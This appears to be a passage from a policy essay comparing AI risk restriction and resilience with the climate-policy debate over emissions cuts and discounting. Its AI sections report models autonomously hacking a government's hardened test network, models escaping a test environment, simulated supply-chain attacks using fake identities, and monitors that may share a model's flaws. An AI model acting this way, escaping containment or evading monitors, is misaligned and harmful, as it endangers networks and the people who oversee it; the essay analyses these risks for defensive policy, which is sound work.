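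Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that some technologies mainly help attackers and others mainly help defenders, so people should speed up the defensive ones, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He calls the approach "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things. He argues that where defence is easy, small groups and small countries can be safe without a powerful central authority. This appeals to people who fear government control of AI as much as AI itself.

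Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of defensive technology, later accepted that defences might not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a cut would be a far stronger intervention than anything in the three congressional proposals.

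### Cybersecurity as a test

In December 2026, AI models broke through some of the strongest defences a government had set up to test them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the company's research systems without human help. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April.

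*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run took about 15 hours and cost only $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. This weakens the comparison with fuzzers, because a fuzzer finds a flaw and leaves a person to plan the attack, whereas these models did both.

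The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The network had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- A wrongly configured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.
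- AISI had turned off some Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates.

The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, so it differed from most companies' systems. But Zorz notes AISI's view that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less alarming results from tests that included real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Some targets appear to be still out of reach, though the trend is bad for defenders who don't improve their security.

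The router error was in a network that AISI had built with a security company, SpecterOps, and whose design the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review. If these experts left a mistake that an AI model could exploit, a hospital with two IT staff will leave many more. The same ability could help the hospital find its mistakes, provided that it runs the model before an attacker does. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains how AISI used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems.

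The best evidence for the defenders comes from mathematical proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The project also turned up bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the best-known one, for an operating system kernel called seL4, took 20 person-years.

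A proof can cover every input to a program up to a certain size, whereas a fuzzer can try only some of them. If the proof holds, even a cleverer attacker will not find a bad input among those it covers. Most defences get weaker as attackers improve, but this kind does not, and AI is making such proofs easier to produce. This supports Buterin's claim that people can choose to develop technologies that favour defence.

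The proofs cover only a small part of what can go wrong. They apply to 239 test entry points and to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of a computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They rule out crashes and memory errors, but not a stolen password, a badly configured router, or harmful code that runs without errors. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes simulations in which the model invented fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. A project whose code is proven never to crash could still accept such a contribution.

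### Who would build the defences?

Resilience is hard for governments to build because legislatures have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and thousands of local organisations have to act on warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking" in the United States, where decades of added procedures and vetoes have weakened the government's ability to get things done. They also admit that restricting AI companies is easier, since the president can do much of it alone.

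Recent reports support their pessimism. State officials say they need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare (Jones, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*, 2026). *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Private money may help. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient to AI (Woollaston, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, 2026). That could pay for a lot of software verification, but a small water company also needs someone to install the improved software.

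The argument that government is weak is therefore awkward for response sceptics. If officials are too slow and ill-informed to supervise half a dozen AI companies, it is hard to see how they will organise the defence of every hospital and waterworks. The best reply is that partial resilience still helps. If half of the country's hospitals improve their security, their patients are safer, whereas a licensing office fails at its main task if it approves even one catastrophic model.

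### Would they stop a misaligned system?

Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson is about misuse, and so are most of the defences in it. When a misaligned system acts by itself, there is no criminal to arrest or customer account to close. The system may also start acting inside the laboratory, before anyone outside knows about its abilities.

In their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that many defences against unaligned AI lie outside the AI system, in existing safeguards such as financial controls and safety rules. This is true but incomplete. A bank that requires two employees to approve a large payment has some protection whether a thief or an AI agent requests it. Fixing the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their test environment in July would also have closed that route, whatever the models were trying to do.

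Other defences would be much less useful, as the table shows.

| Defence | Against a criminal using AI | Against a misaligned system acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software or proving it free of certain flaws | Closes a route | Closes the same route |
| Refusing harmful requests, vetting users | Helps unless the criminal finds a way around it | Little help, as there is no malicious user |
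| Screening synthetic biology orders | Helps | Helps if the system must use a screened supplier |
| Vaccines and cleaner air | Limit the damage | Limit the damage from one attack, less so from a series |
| Backups | Speed recovery | Help only while people control the systems they restore |
| AI systems that watch for attacks | Help | May fail if they share the attacker's training flaws |
| Widely available open-weight models | Help defenders and criminals | May make a dangerous system harder to contain |

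Defences are more likely to fail against repeated attacks. Three defences that each stop 80% of attacks together let through 0.8%, which might be enough to deter a criminal who fears arrest. But an AI system that made 100 independent attempts would have about a 55% chance of getting through at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168, and at that price 100 attempts would cost under $17,000. Defenders can lower that chance of success by noticing the early failed attempts and responding, so it matters a great deal that AISI's test had no active defenders.

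Using AI for defence also creates a risk. If a company uses copies of one model both to do its work and to watch for misbehaviour, the same training flaw may affect all the copies. Kapoor and Narayanan favour simpler monitors, which would reduce this problem but may not understand what a much more capable system is doing.

Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that some of their own proposals could make matters worse. They sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help however AI develops, and include a free press, technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes promoting competition and releasing open models. These measures would spread power and help defenders if AI develops as they expect, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Kapoor and Narayanan would pursue this group cautiously for now and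 be ready to change course. That is reasonable advice for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Resilience also depends on someone being left to recover. A country can restore its power grid after an attack and learn from the experience, but it can't recover if it permanently loses control of the systems that run the grid. Kapoor and Narayanan think this outcome is speculative and that people can keep capable systems from gaining so much power. Readers who doubt that will want no one to build the dangerous system, or at least not until its developers understand it much better.

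### Using restrictions to buy time

Most defences take time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced AI "might be helpful in the short run". They say testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. But they object to relying on restrictions for years while neglecting everything else.

OpenAI combined restriction and defence in August 2026. It delayed releasing Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, defined partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Days later, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refused fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

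How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders can fix their systems. Suppose defenders get a powerful new model today and criminals get an equally good one in eight months. A software company that can repair its products in two months needs no further delay. A hospital that needs ten months would be exposed for two, so a rule that kept the model from criminals for two more months would protect it. A water company that needs four years would gain almost nothing from the rule. Short restrictions are therefore most useful to organisations that need only a little more time, and only if they use it. Constantin reports that after the December test the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

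Delaying a model's release gives less time to prepare for misalignment, because a misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. A restriction would have to apply earlier, to training or to the model's use inside the company. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a small example. A longer wait could give the company time to examine the model and repair its sandboxes, and outside evaluators time to check that work.

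Resilience and restriction are partly substitutes because each makes the other less valuable. Anna was willing to pay up to $500 billion for a licensing law when she expected a catastrophe to destroy $100 trillion. If better defences would halve that loss, the law would be worth only $250 billion to her. The two approaches conflict directly over open-weight models, because governments may need to permit them for resilience but must restrict them for nonproliferation.

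In most other respects, stronger defences and limits on developers complement each other. Against misuse, resilience can plausibly provide most of the protection, with short restrictions to give defenders a head start. It can't replace limits on developers when the danger is a misaligned model, because the first place that needs strong defences is the laboratory that trains it. Only OpenAI can secure its own test environment; hospitals and power companies can't do it. A law requiring OpenAI to do so would be both a resilience measure and a restriction on an AI developer.

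## How did the same split play out in the climate debate?

Climate policy involves a similar choice between stronger defences and limits at the source. Since the 1990s, people have argued about whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions or adapt to a warmer world. Many opponents of cuts accepted that humans were warming the planet. Enough time has passed to check many of the predictions made by both sides.

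### Four kinds of doubt

In 2004 the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf divided climate sceptics into three groups. Trend sceptics deny that the world is warming. Attribution sceptics accept the warming but put it down to natural causes, and impact sceptics think it is harmless or even good. SourceWatch's *Stefan Rahmstorf* quotes him as saying that these groups quarrel with one another, "sometimes ferociously". *Uncertain climate*, a study of British opinion by Poortinga, Spence and colleagues, found that doubts about the impact of warming were fairly common, while far fewer people doubted the trend or its cause. People who had one kind of doubt also tended to have the others.

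None of these groups includes a person who accepts that warming is real, man-made and harmful, but opposes the remedies. Capstick and Pidgeon (2013) added this category in *What is climate change scepticism?* They held discussions with 47 people in Bristol, then asked 500 people across Britain how far they agreed with 20 statements. Most of the answers fell into two clusters, "epistemic scepticism" (doubt about the science and the scientists) and "response scepticism" (doubt that action would achieve anything). About 35% of respondents agreed that politicians could do very little about climate change, and 13% saw no point in acting because nobody else was.

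Response scepticism was more strongly linked to lack of concern than epistemic scepticism was (a correlation of −0.40, compared with −0.25). This is weak evidence that people who say they object only to the remedies don't really care about the problem, because Capstick and Pidgeon's cluster also included people who were bored with the subject, thought it was too late, or even called climate change a scam. The result is much more informative about fatalism among the British public than about an economist who has compared the costs of two policies.

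### The Senate votes 95–0

In 1992 governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on voluntary goals for limiting emissions, which most rich countries missed. In 1995 they decided to negotiate binding limits for rich countries only, and to complete the negotiations at Kyoto in December 1997. Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

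The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for signing any climate agreement. Developing countries had to accept new limits over the same period, and the agreement had to avoid seriously harming the American economy.

The senators who voted for the resolution disagreed about the science. According to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Byrd thought that humans were probably warming the planet and that the evidence justified "taking some action and taking it now". He wanted every large emitter to make binding commitments, though poorer countries could start with modest ones. Hagel said in the same debate that scientists had not come close to showing there was a problem. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997), Larry Craig of Idaho, another sponsor, had said in June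 that any warming caused by humans would be "slight". Of the three, only Byrd was clearly a response sceptic, and he was objecting to one treaty.

Their case against the treaty covered most of the layers. Byrd expected China's emissions to overtake America's by 2015, which would undermine the treaty's goals. He also feared that factories would move to countries without emissions limits, taking West Virginian jobs with them. Hagel cited a draft study for the Energy Department, which found that limits on six heavy industries would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement.

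Forecasts of job losses varied widely. An article that Hagel put into the record predicted 250,000 lost jobs. Hagel also quoted a trade union estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky mentioned losses of up to 600,000 a year. The Clinton administration had promised its own economic model but gave up on producing one.

President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 for the same two reasons the Senate had given. The Yale economist William Nordhaus found no sign of economic analysis behind Bush's decision. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, adds that the analysis the Bush administration published a year later showed that Kyoto was costly, but did not show that binding limits were a mistake.

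Byrd was right about China, whose emissions overtook those of the United States in about 2006, nine years earlier than he had expected. But later events cast doubt on whether the exemption was most opponents' real objection. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, China, India and nearly every other country set targets for their own emissions. The targets were not legally binding, so they only partly met the Senate's first condition, but they were a large step towards it. The United States has still left the agreement twice.

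Both sponsors later took the problem more seriously. In 2009 Byrd warned the coal industry not to deny the mounting scientific evidence, and in 2014 Hagel, by then defence secretary, called climate change a "threat multiplier".

### Lomborg and the Copenhagen Consensus

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, is probably the best-known response sceptic on climate. He accepts that humans are warming the planet and that this will cause real damage, but argues that large, early cuts in emissions are a poor use of money. In 2004 his Copenhagen Consensus project asked eight leading economists how they would spend $50 billion to do the most good. They ranked HIV prevention first and three climate proposals, including the Kyoto Protocol, last.

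The exercise makes people compare good causes, which governments often avoid. But it assumes that money saved on climate policy would go to HIV clinics, and no treasury reallocates money that way. The ranking also depends heavily on how much weight the judges give to the distant future, because HIV prevention saves lives within a few years and a carbon tax does most of its good after many decades.

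The panel was also judging particular proposals. In 2009 Lomborg convened another group of economists to compare climate policies with each other, and they ranked clean energy research near the top and carbon taxes at the bottom. A year later he called for spending about $100 billion a year on clean technology, funded by a modest carbon tax. He offers this as a replacement for large near-term emissions cuts.

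### Five critics and a government report

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all long-standing critics of mainstream climate science. They accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but think the warming may do less economic damage than people believe and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also argue that American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

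In their chapter on economics, they point out that the death rate from extreme weather has fallen by a factor of fifty, and that weather disasters have destroyed a shrinking share of world output since 1990. Both trends are good news, but neither measures the effect of warming, because better forecasts, stronger buildings and rising incomes can cut deaths even while heatwaves get worse. Measuring that effect requires comparing actual deaths with the number that would have occurred in the same richer world without the warming. Their claim that most damage projections describe a smaller improvement in living standards, not a fall below today's level, is better supported.

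More than 85 scientists wrote a joint rebuttal, accusing the five of using evidence selectively and misusing other people's research. The US National Academies concluded in September that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group.

Christy also featured in the 1997 Senate debate, when Hagel quoted his testimony that satellite and balloon data showed no catastrophic warming and that nobody had convincingly detected a human effect on the climate. The 2025 report puts much more weight on the size of the damage and the futility of American action. But Christy and his co-authors still dispute a good deal of climate science, so their report mixes impact and response scepticism.

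### Stern, Nordhaus and the value of the future

The most instructive dispute was between economists who agreed on the science. In 2006 the British government published a review by the economist Nicholas Stern, who recommended immediate, deep cuts in emissions. He estimated that the cuts would cost about 1% of world output a year, while inaction would be like losing at least 5% of output every year, forever, and perhaps 20% or more. Nordhaus, who had built the first widely used model of climate and the economy, thought Stern's results were correct "in sign if not in size". He wanted a carbon tax that started low and rose steadily, a path he called the "climate-policy ramp".

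Most of the gap between them came from the discount rate, which economists use to convert future costs into today's money. If money earns 3% a year, $100 today grows to $103 next year, so a bill for $103 due next year is equivalent to $100 now. Over a century, a small difference in the rate greatly changes the present value of a future cost.

| Discount rate | Where the rate comes from | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
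|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $249 |
| 2% | Median answer in a later survey of experts | $138 |
| 4.3% | A textbook's figure for Nordhaus | $15 |
| 5.5% | Roughly the return on capital in the early decades of Nordhaus's model | $4.73 |
| 6% | Typical assumptions of Stern's critics | $2.95 |

A government should spend up to $249 to prevent the damage if it uses a discount rate of 1.4%, but less than $5 if it uses 5.5%, a roughly 53-fold difference.

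The rate comes from a formula by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

where

- r is the discount rate;
- δ is the amount by which people's welfare counts for less each year simply because it comes later;
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person;
- η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

Stern thought it was wrong to give people less weight because they were born later, so he set δ at only 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With growth of 1.3% and η of 1, his discount rate was 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought most economists would choose values near 2 for all three terms, for a rate of 2% + 2 × 2% = 6%.

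Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, shows how much follows from this. Suppose the world gives up 1% of its output now to prevent damage of 5% of output in a hundred years. The benefit for each dollar spent is

5 × e^(100 × (g − r)).

With Stern's numbers the answer is about $4.50, and with the critics' numbers it is about 9 cents. The policy is an obvious bargain in the first calculation and an obvious waste in the second, although both describe the same climate.

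Nordhaus tested the same point in his own model. His standard assumptions gave a tax of about $17 per ton of carbon in 2005, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100. When he switched to Stern's near-zero δ, the starting tax rose to $159. When he kept δ near zero but raised η to 2.25, so that extra money mattered much less to richer people, the starting tax fell back to under $20.

That last run shows that Nordhaus could treat generations as equals and still recommend a slow start, because he expected future people to be much richer. On the Stern Review's own figures, average consumption would grow from $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200, and severe climate damage would reduce that to $81,000. Nordhaus doubted that people living on $7,600 should make large sacrifices for people living on $81,000.

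He also thought a near-zero rate had absurd results. If scientists found a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards, Stern's method would justify paying 15% of the world's consumption today, or about $7 trillion, to remove it.

Critics of Nordhaus answer that impatience is a poor guide to what people owe each other. CORE Econ's *Discounting, external effects, and the future of the planet* argues that preferring to have your own money sooner is no reason to care less about other people's needs later. Nordhaus has a better argument in the return on capital. If other investments earn 5% a year, the world could leave its descendants richer by making those investments and using the proceeds to pay for the damage. But this compensates them only if the present generation makes the investments and passes on the proceeds, rather than avoiding the cost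 of cutting emissions and spending the savings on itself. Even if descendants are richer on average, many of the people whom warming will hurt most live in countries that may still be poor in 2100.

Professional opinion has since moved towards Stern. Howes, Jotzo and Wyrwoll reported in *Nordhaus, Stern, and Garnaut* (2011) that there was no longer a consensus among economists for a gradual response. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed about 200 experts, whose median long-run discount rate was 2%. According to Skeptical Science, a lower discount rate was the largest single reason a major recent estimate of the damage from each ton of carbon dioxide was so much higher than the US government's.

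Opponents of climate policy used Nordhaus's criticisms. A post from the Cato Institute, for instance, quoted his $7 trillion example against Stern. But Nordhaus still supported intervention, though less of it than Stern did. *A Review of the Stern Review*, by two other critics, similarly concludes that "doing nothing in the short term is not advisable even on economic grounds". Its authors worried that Stern's weak economics would let opponents attack his errors and ignore the rest of his case.

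### Can the worst case dominate the calculation?

Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus about Stern's discount rate but still thought Stern might be right to want strong action. Weitzman thought the best reason to cut emissions was to insure against a small chance of ruin.

His argument depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become less likely as they get worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10 units of welfare, for an expected loss of 1. If each loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, the larger losses add 0.1, then 0.01, and so on, so the total is about 1.1 and the worst cases hardly matter. If each loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely, every step adds another 1 and the total has no limit. Statisticians call the second kind of distribution "fat-tailed".

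Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate change has a fat tail: nobody has seen the planet warm this far and this fast, so past data can't rule out extreme damage. Under common assumptions about risk, welfare losses also grow without limit as people's income approaches zero. The expected loss can then become infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem", and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. In *Climate Shock* (2015), he and Gernot Wagner put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about one in ten on the emissions path they thought likely.

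Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution was important but thought that the theorem applied only under limited conditions. His 2010 draft explains that it requires both fat tails and very strong aversion to risk. The second requirement is hard to accept. Taken literally, it means that people would give up almost everything they have to avoid even the tiniest chance of total ruin, yet people accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road. *Testing the dismal theorem* looked for fat tails in the results of three widely used climate-economy models. Two of the models gave the theorem no support, and the third supported it mainly at low discount rates. But those models may leave out the disasters that worried Weitzman.

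The philosopher Corey Dethier observes that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities a government should consider. New temperature records could not settle that second question. Weitzman's argument for treating climate policy as insurance works best without the claim that the expected loss is infinite. A one in ten chance of 6°C of warming would justify a large premium even if the loss had a limit.

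Research has since made the most extreme warming less likely, but it has also removed much of the hope that the problem would be mild. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

### How the forecasts turned out

The scientists' forecasts of warming were mostly accurate. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 14 matched the later warming after accounting for actual emissions. Hagel told the Senate that 18 years of satellite measurements showed slight cooling, but the satellites had been drifting in their orbits, and Christy and Spencer's own corrected record now shows steady warming. In 2024 the world was about 1.55°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century,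 according to the World Meteorological Organization.

Forecasts of future warming have fallen. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, expected the policies in force in 2015 to lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100, and by late 2025 its estimate was 2.6°C. Some earlier warnings were too gloomy from the start. Many studies and news reports treated a scenario with about 4 to 5°C of warming as "business as usual", although it assumed a huge expansion of coal that was never likely. In *Emissions – the 'Business as Usual' Story Is Misleading* (2020), Hausfather and Peters asked other researchers to stop presenting it that way.

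Nordhaus's estimates of the damage from warming rose while the expected temperature fell. In the early 1990s his model put the damage from 3°C of warming at 1.3% of world output. The version he published with Lint Barrage in 2024 puts it at 3.1%, and its recommended limit on warming is considerably lower. The IPCC has also concluded that several kinds of serious harm begin at lower temperatures than it used to think.

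Some of the most alarming economic estimates have not held up when checked. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimated in a 2024 *Nature* paper that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income within 26 years. Other economists then showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the long-run results, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025.

Little evidence so far supports Byrd's fear that industry would move abroad. In 2005 the European Union began requiring power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions, and Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that this had driven manufacturing emissions abroad. But the EU had given industries exposed to foreign competition most of their permits for free, so a stricter scheme might have had a different result.

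**Cost.** Opponents of cutting pollution usually overestimated its cost, and so did many economists who supported it. The table compares three forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Climate-economy models expected the cost of solar power systems to fall by 2.6% a year, on average, from 2010 to 2020 | It fell by 15% a year |
| American utilities expected permits for the pollution that causes acid rain to cost up to $1,500 a ton | They sold for about $70 to $160 in the first few annual auctions |
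| In 2004 Germany's environment minister said support for renewable power would cost a household about €1 a month | By 2014 it cost about €18 |

The solar figures come from Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022), who collected 2,905 projections for the decade. In every projection, the cost fell by less than 6% a year. At the average forecast rate, it would have dropped by 23% over ten years, but it actually dropped by about 80%. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) found a milder version of the same pattern in more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost far more often than they underestimated it, partly because they didn't foresee how companies would adapt.

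Supporters of climate policy who said it would cost almost nothing made the opposite error: they were wrong about the people who paid first. In Germany, the government promised early solar and wind producers high prices for 20 years, and households paid for this through their electricity bills.

The senators' 1997 predictions of job losses remain untested, because the United States never adopted the treaty. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan later came closer to a test. It aimed to cut power stations' emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and it never took effect, but power companies reached the target in 2019 anyway, largely because gas and renewables had become cheaper than coal. Reaching the target was therefore cheaper than opponents had claimed and depended less on the rule than supporters had claimed.

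**Effectiveness.** Ten years after the Senate vote, Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute said in *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary* that Europe was proving that a government could spend a lot on cutting emissions "without actually cutting them". By 2023 the EU's emissions were about 37% below their 1990 level. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew from about 24 billion tonnes in 1997 to about 38 billion in 2025, mostly because of growth in the developing countries that Byrd had wanted to include.

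Both sides in 1997 missed how a few countries' policies would eventually affect everyone else. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attribute roughly 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to policies that helped the market grow, such as Germany's. Chinese factories expanded to supply that market, and cheap panels then spread to countries with no climate treaty obligations. Counting only the emissions Germany avoided at home would have made its subsidies look like very poor value.

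Nordhaus's case for a slow start is weaker if solar power became cheap largely because people bought it early, since waiting would have delayed the fall in price. He expected richer societies to cut emissions more cheaply later, and he wanted investment in research in the meantime.

The campaigners' deadlines have not proved very accurate either. When Tony Blair launched the Stern Review in 2006, he warned that without radical international action within 10 to 15 years, the world might lose the chance to control rising temperatures. Governments did much less than he asked. The delay has made warming worse and probably put the 1.5°C goal out of reach, but the warming expected in 2100 still fell during those years.

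### What changed minds, and what didn't

Jerry Taylor spent more than twenty years at Cato, where he became one of the best-known opponents of climate policy. In *What Changed My Mind About Climate Change?* (2019), he describes how he came to support a carbon tax. After a television debate, his opponent told him to reread the scientist James Hansen's 1988 testimony to Congress. Taylor had been saying that Hansen's forecast was far too high. When he checked, he found that Hansen had given three scenarios and that Taylor's source had used only the most extreme one.

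Taylor became more careful about the science but continued to oppose action because of its cost. He abandoned that position after talking to Bob Litterman, a former head of risk management at Goldman Sachs. Litterman argued that investors pay a great deal to protect themselves against risks they can't spread, and that a risk to the whole planet can't be spread. Taylor had been asking whether the most likely amount of warming justified the cost, and he now thought he should have considered the whole range of outcomes. This is Weitzman's insurance argument in a form that appealed to a believer in markets. Taylor left Cato in 2014 to start the Niskanen Center, which made the conservative case for a carbon tax.

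In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay ran experiments on whether a proposed remedy affects people's belief in the problem. They gave Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with different remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast of warming, compared with 55% when it was a free-market approach that might benefit American companies. Democrats' answers hardly changed.

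Liberals behaved similarly on crime. When the proposed remedy for violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened. The experiments measured what people said just after reading a short text, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. They suggest that some people who dispute the size of a problem are really objecting to the remedy, and that more evidence about the problem is unlikely to persuade them.

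Hagel's 1997 speech fits this pattern. He called the need for the treaty "questionable" but the harm from it "certain". He demanded near-proof from climate models but accepted economic models with much less scrutiny, even though their job forecasts differed by a factor of five or more. Supporters of climate policy can make the opposite mistake by exaggerating the danger because they already like the remedy.

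### Is "delay" a fair label?

Some researchers think that response scepticism has replaced denial as the main obstacle to climate policy. In *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues list 12 arguments for doing little and sort them into four families:

- **Redirecting responsibility.** Other people or countries should act first.
- **Pushing mild solutions.** New technology or voluntary measures will be enough.
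- **Stressing the downsides.** Action will hurt the poor or lower living standards.
- **Surrender.** Change is impossible, or it is already too late.

The list is useful because the arguments often appear together and the same person may move from one to another. A company that says poor families can't afford a carbon tax may drop the point as soon as someone proposes returning the money to those families. Lamb and colleagues accept that many of the arguments contain some truth, but object when people use them to misrepresent the choices or make action look impossible.

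Still, the label can be used to dismiss an honest objection without answering it. Byrd said that limits on rich countries would achieve little if China's emissions kept growing. On this list, that counts as redirecting responsibility, but it was also an accurate forecast. Germany's poorer households did pay more for electricity, and Nordhaus's climate-policy ramp is by design an argument for doing less now. Calling all of this delay assumes that fast action is right, which is what the two sides disagree about. A better test is whether the speaker would accept a remedy that dealt with the objection. Byrd described one in some detail, while Hagel said that he wanted certainty about the problem before any solution.

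### Climate policy in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Bill Gates published *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, a memo to delegates at that year's UN climate conference. He said climate change would have serious consequences, especially for the poorest people, but would not end civilisation. He wanted governments to judge their policies by how much they improved human lives, and thought focusing too much on short-term emissions goals was drawing money away from health and farming.

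Gates's argument resembles Lomborg's and has the same weakness, because money that governments save on climate policy might not go to vaccines. In 2025 the US government was cutting both foreign aid and climate programmes. But Gates has put billions of dollars into clean energy, wants emissions to fall to zero, and wrote that every tenth of a degree matters. President Trump nevertheless announced that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong and that the war on the climate "hoax" had been won. His reaction shows how easily opponents can present a dispute about priorities as evidence that there is no problem.

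Trump's government has gone much further than the Senate did in 1997. In January 2026 it said it would leave the 1992 climate treaty, which the Senate had approved and Byrd had wanted to strengthen. The next month the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. Health and environmental groups quickly sued to restore it.

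When the EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it disputed the science and relied partly on the Energy Department's report. In its final decision, it argued mainly that Congress had never given it the power to regulate greenhouse gases. It added that even if every American vehicle stopped emitting them, the effect on the global climate by 2100 would not be "material". So the US government ended its most important climate rules by arguing about who should decide and whether regulation would make much difference, without needing to win the argument about the science.

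The claim about tractability is true of almost any single measure, because hundreds of countries and industries each contribute a small share of global emissions. If they all reasoned like the EPA, none of them would cut emissions. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimates that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will add about 0.1°C to expected warming. That is a small part of the total, but it equals a tenth of the fall in expected warming that Climate Action Tracker reports since 2015.

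The same UN report projects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments keep their latest promises. Global emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. But Lauri Myllyvirta found in an analysis for Carbon Brief that China's carbon dioxide emissions had been flat or falling since early 2024, mainly because the country was building so much solar and wind power.

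## Which lessons from climate apply to AI?

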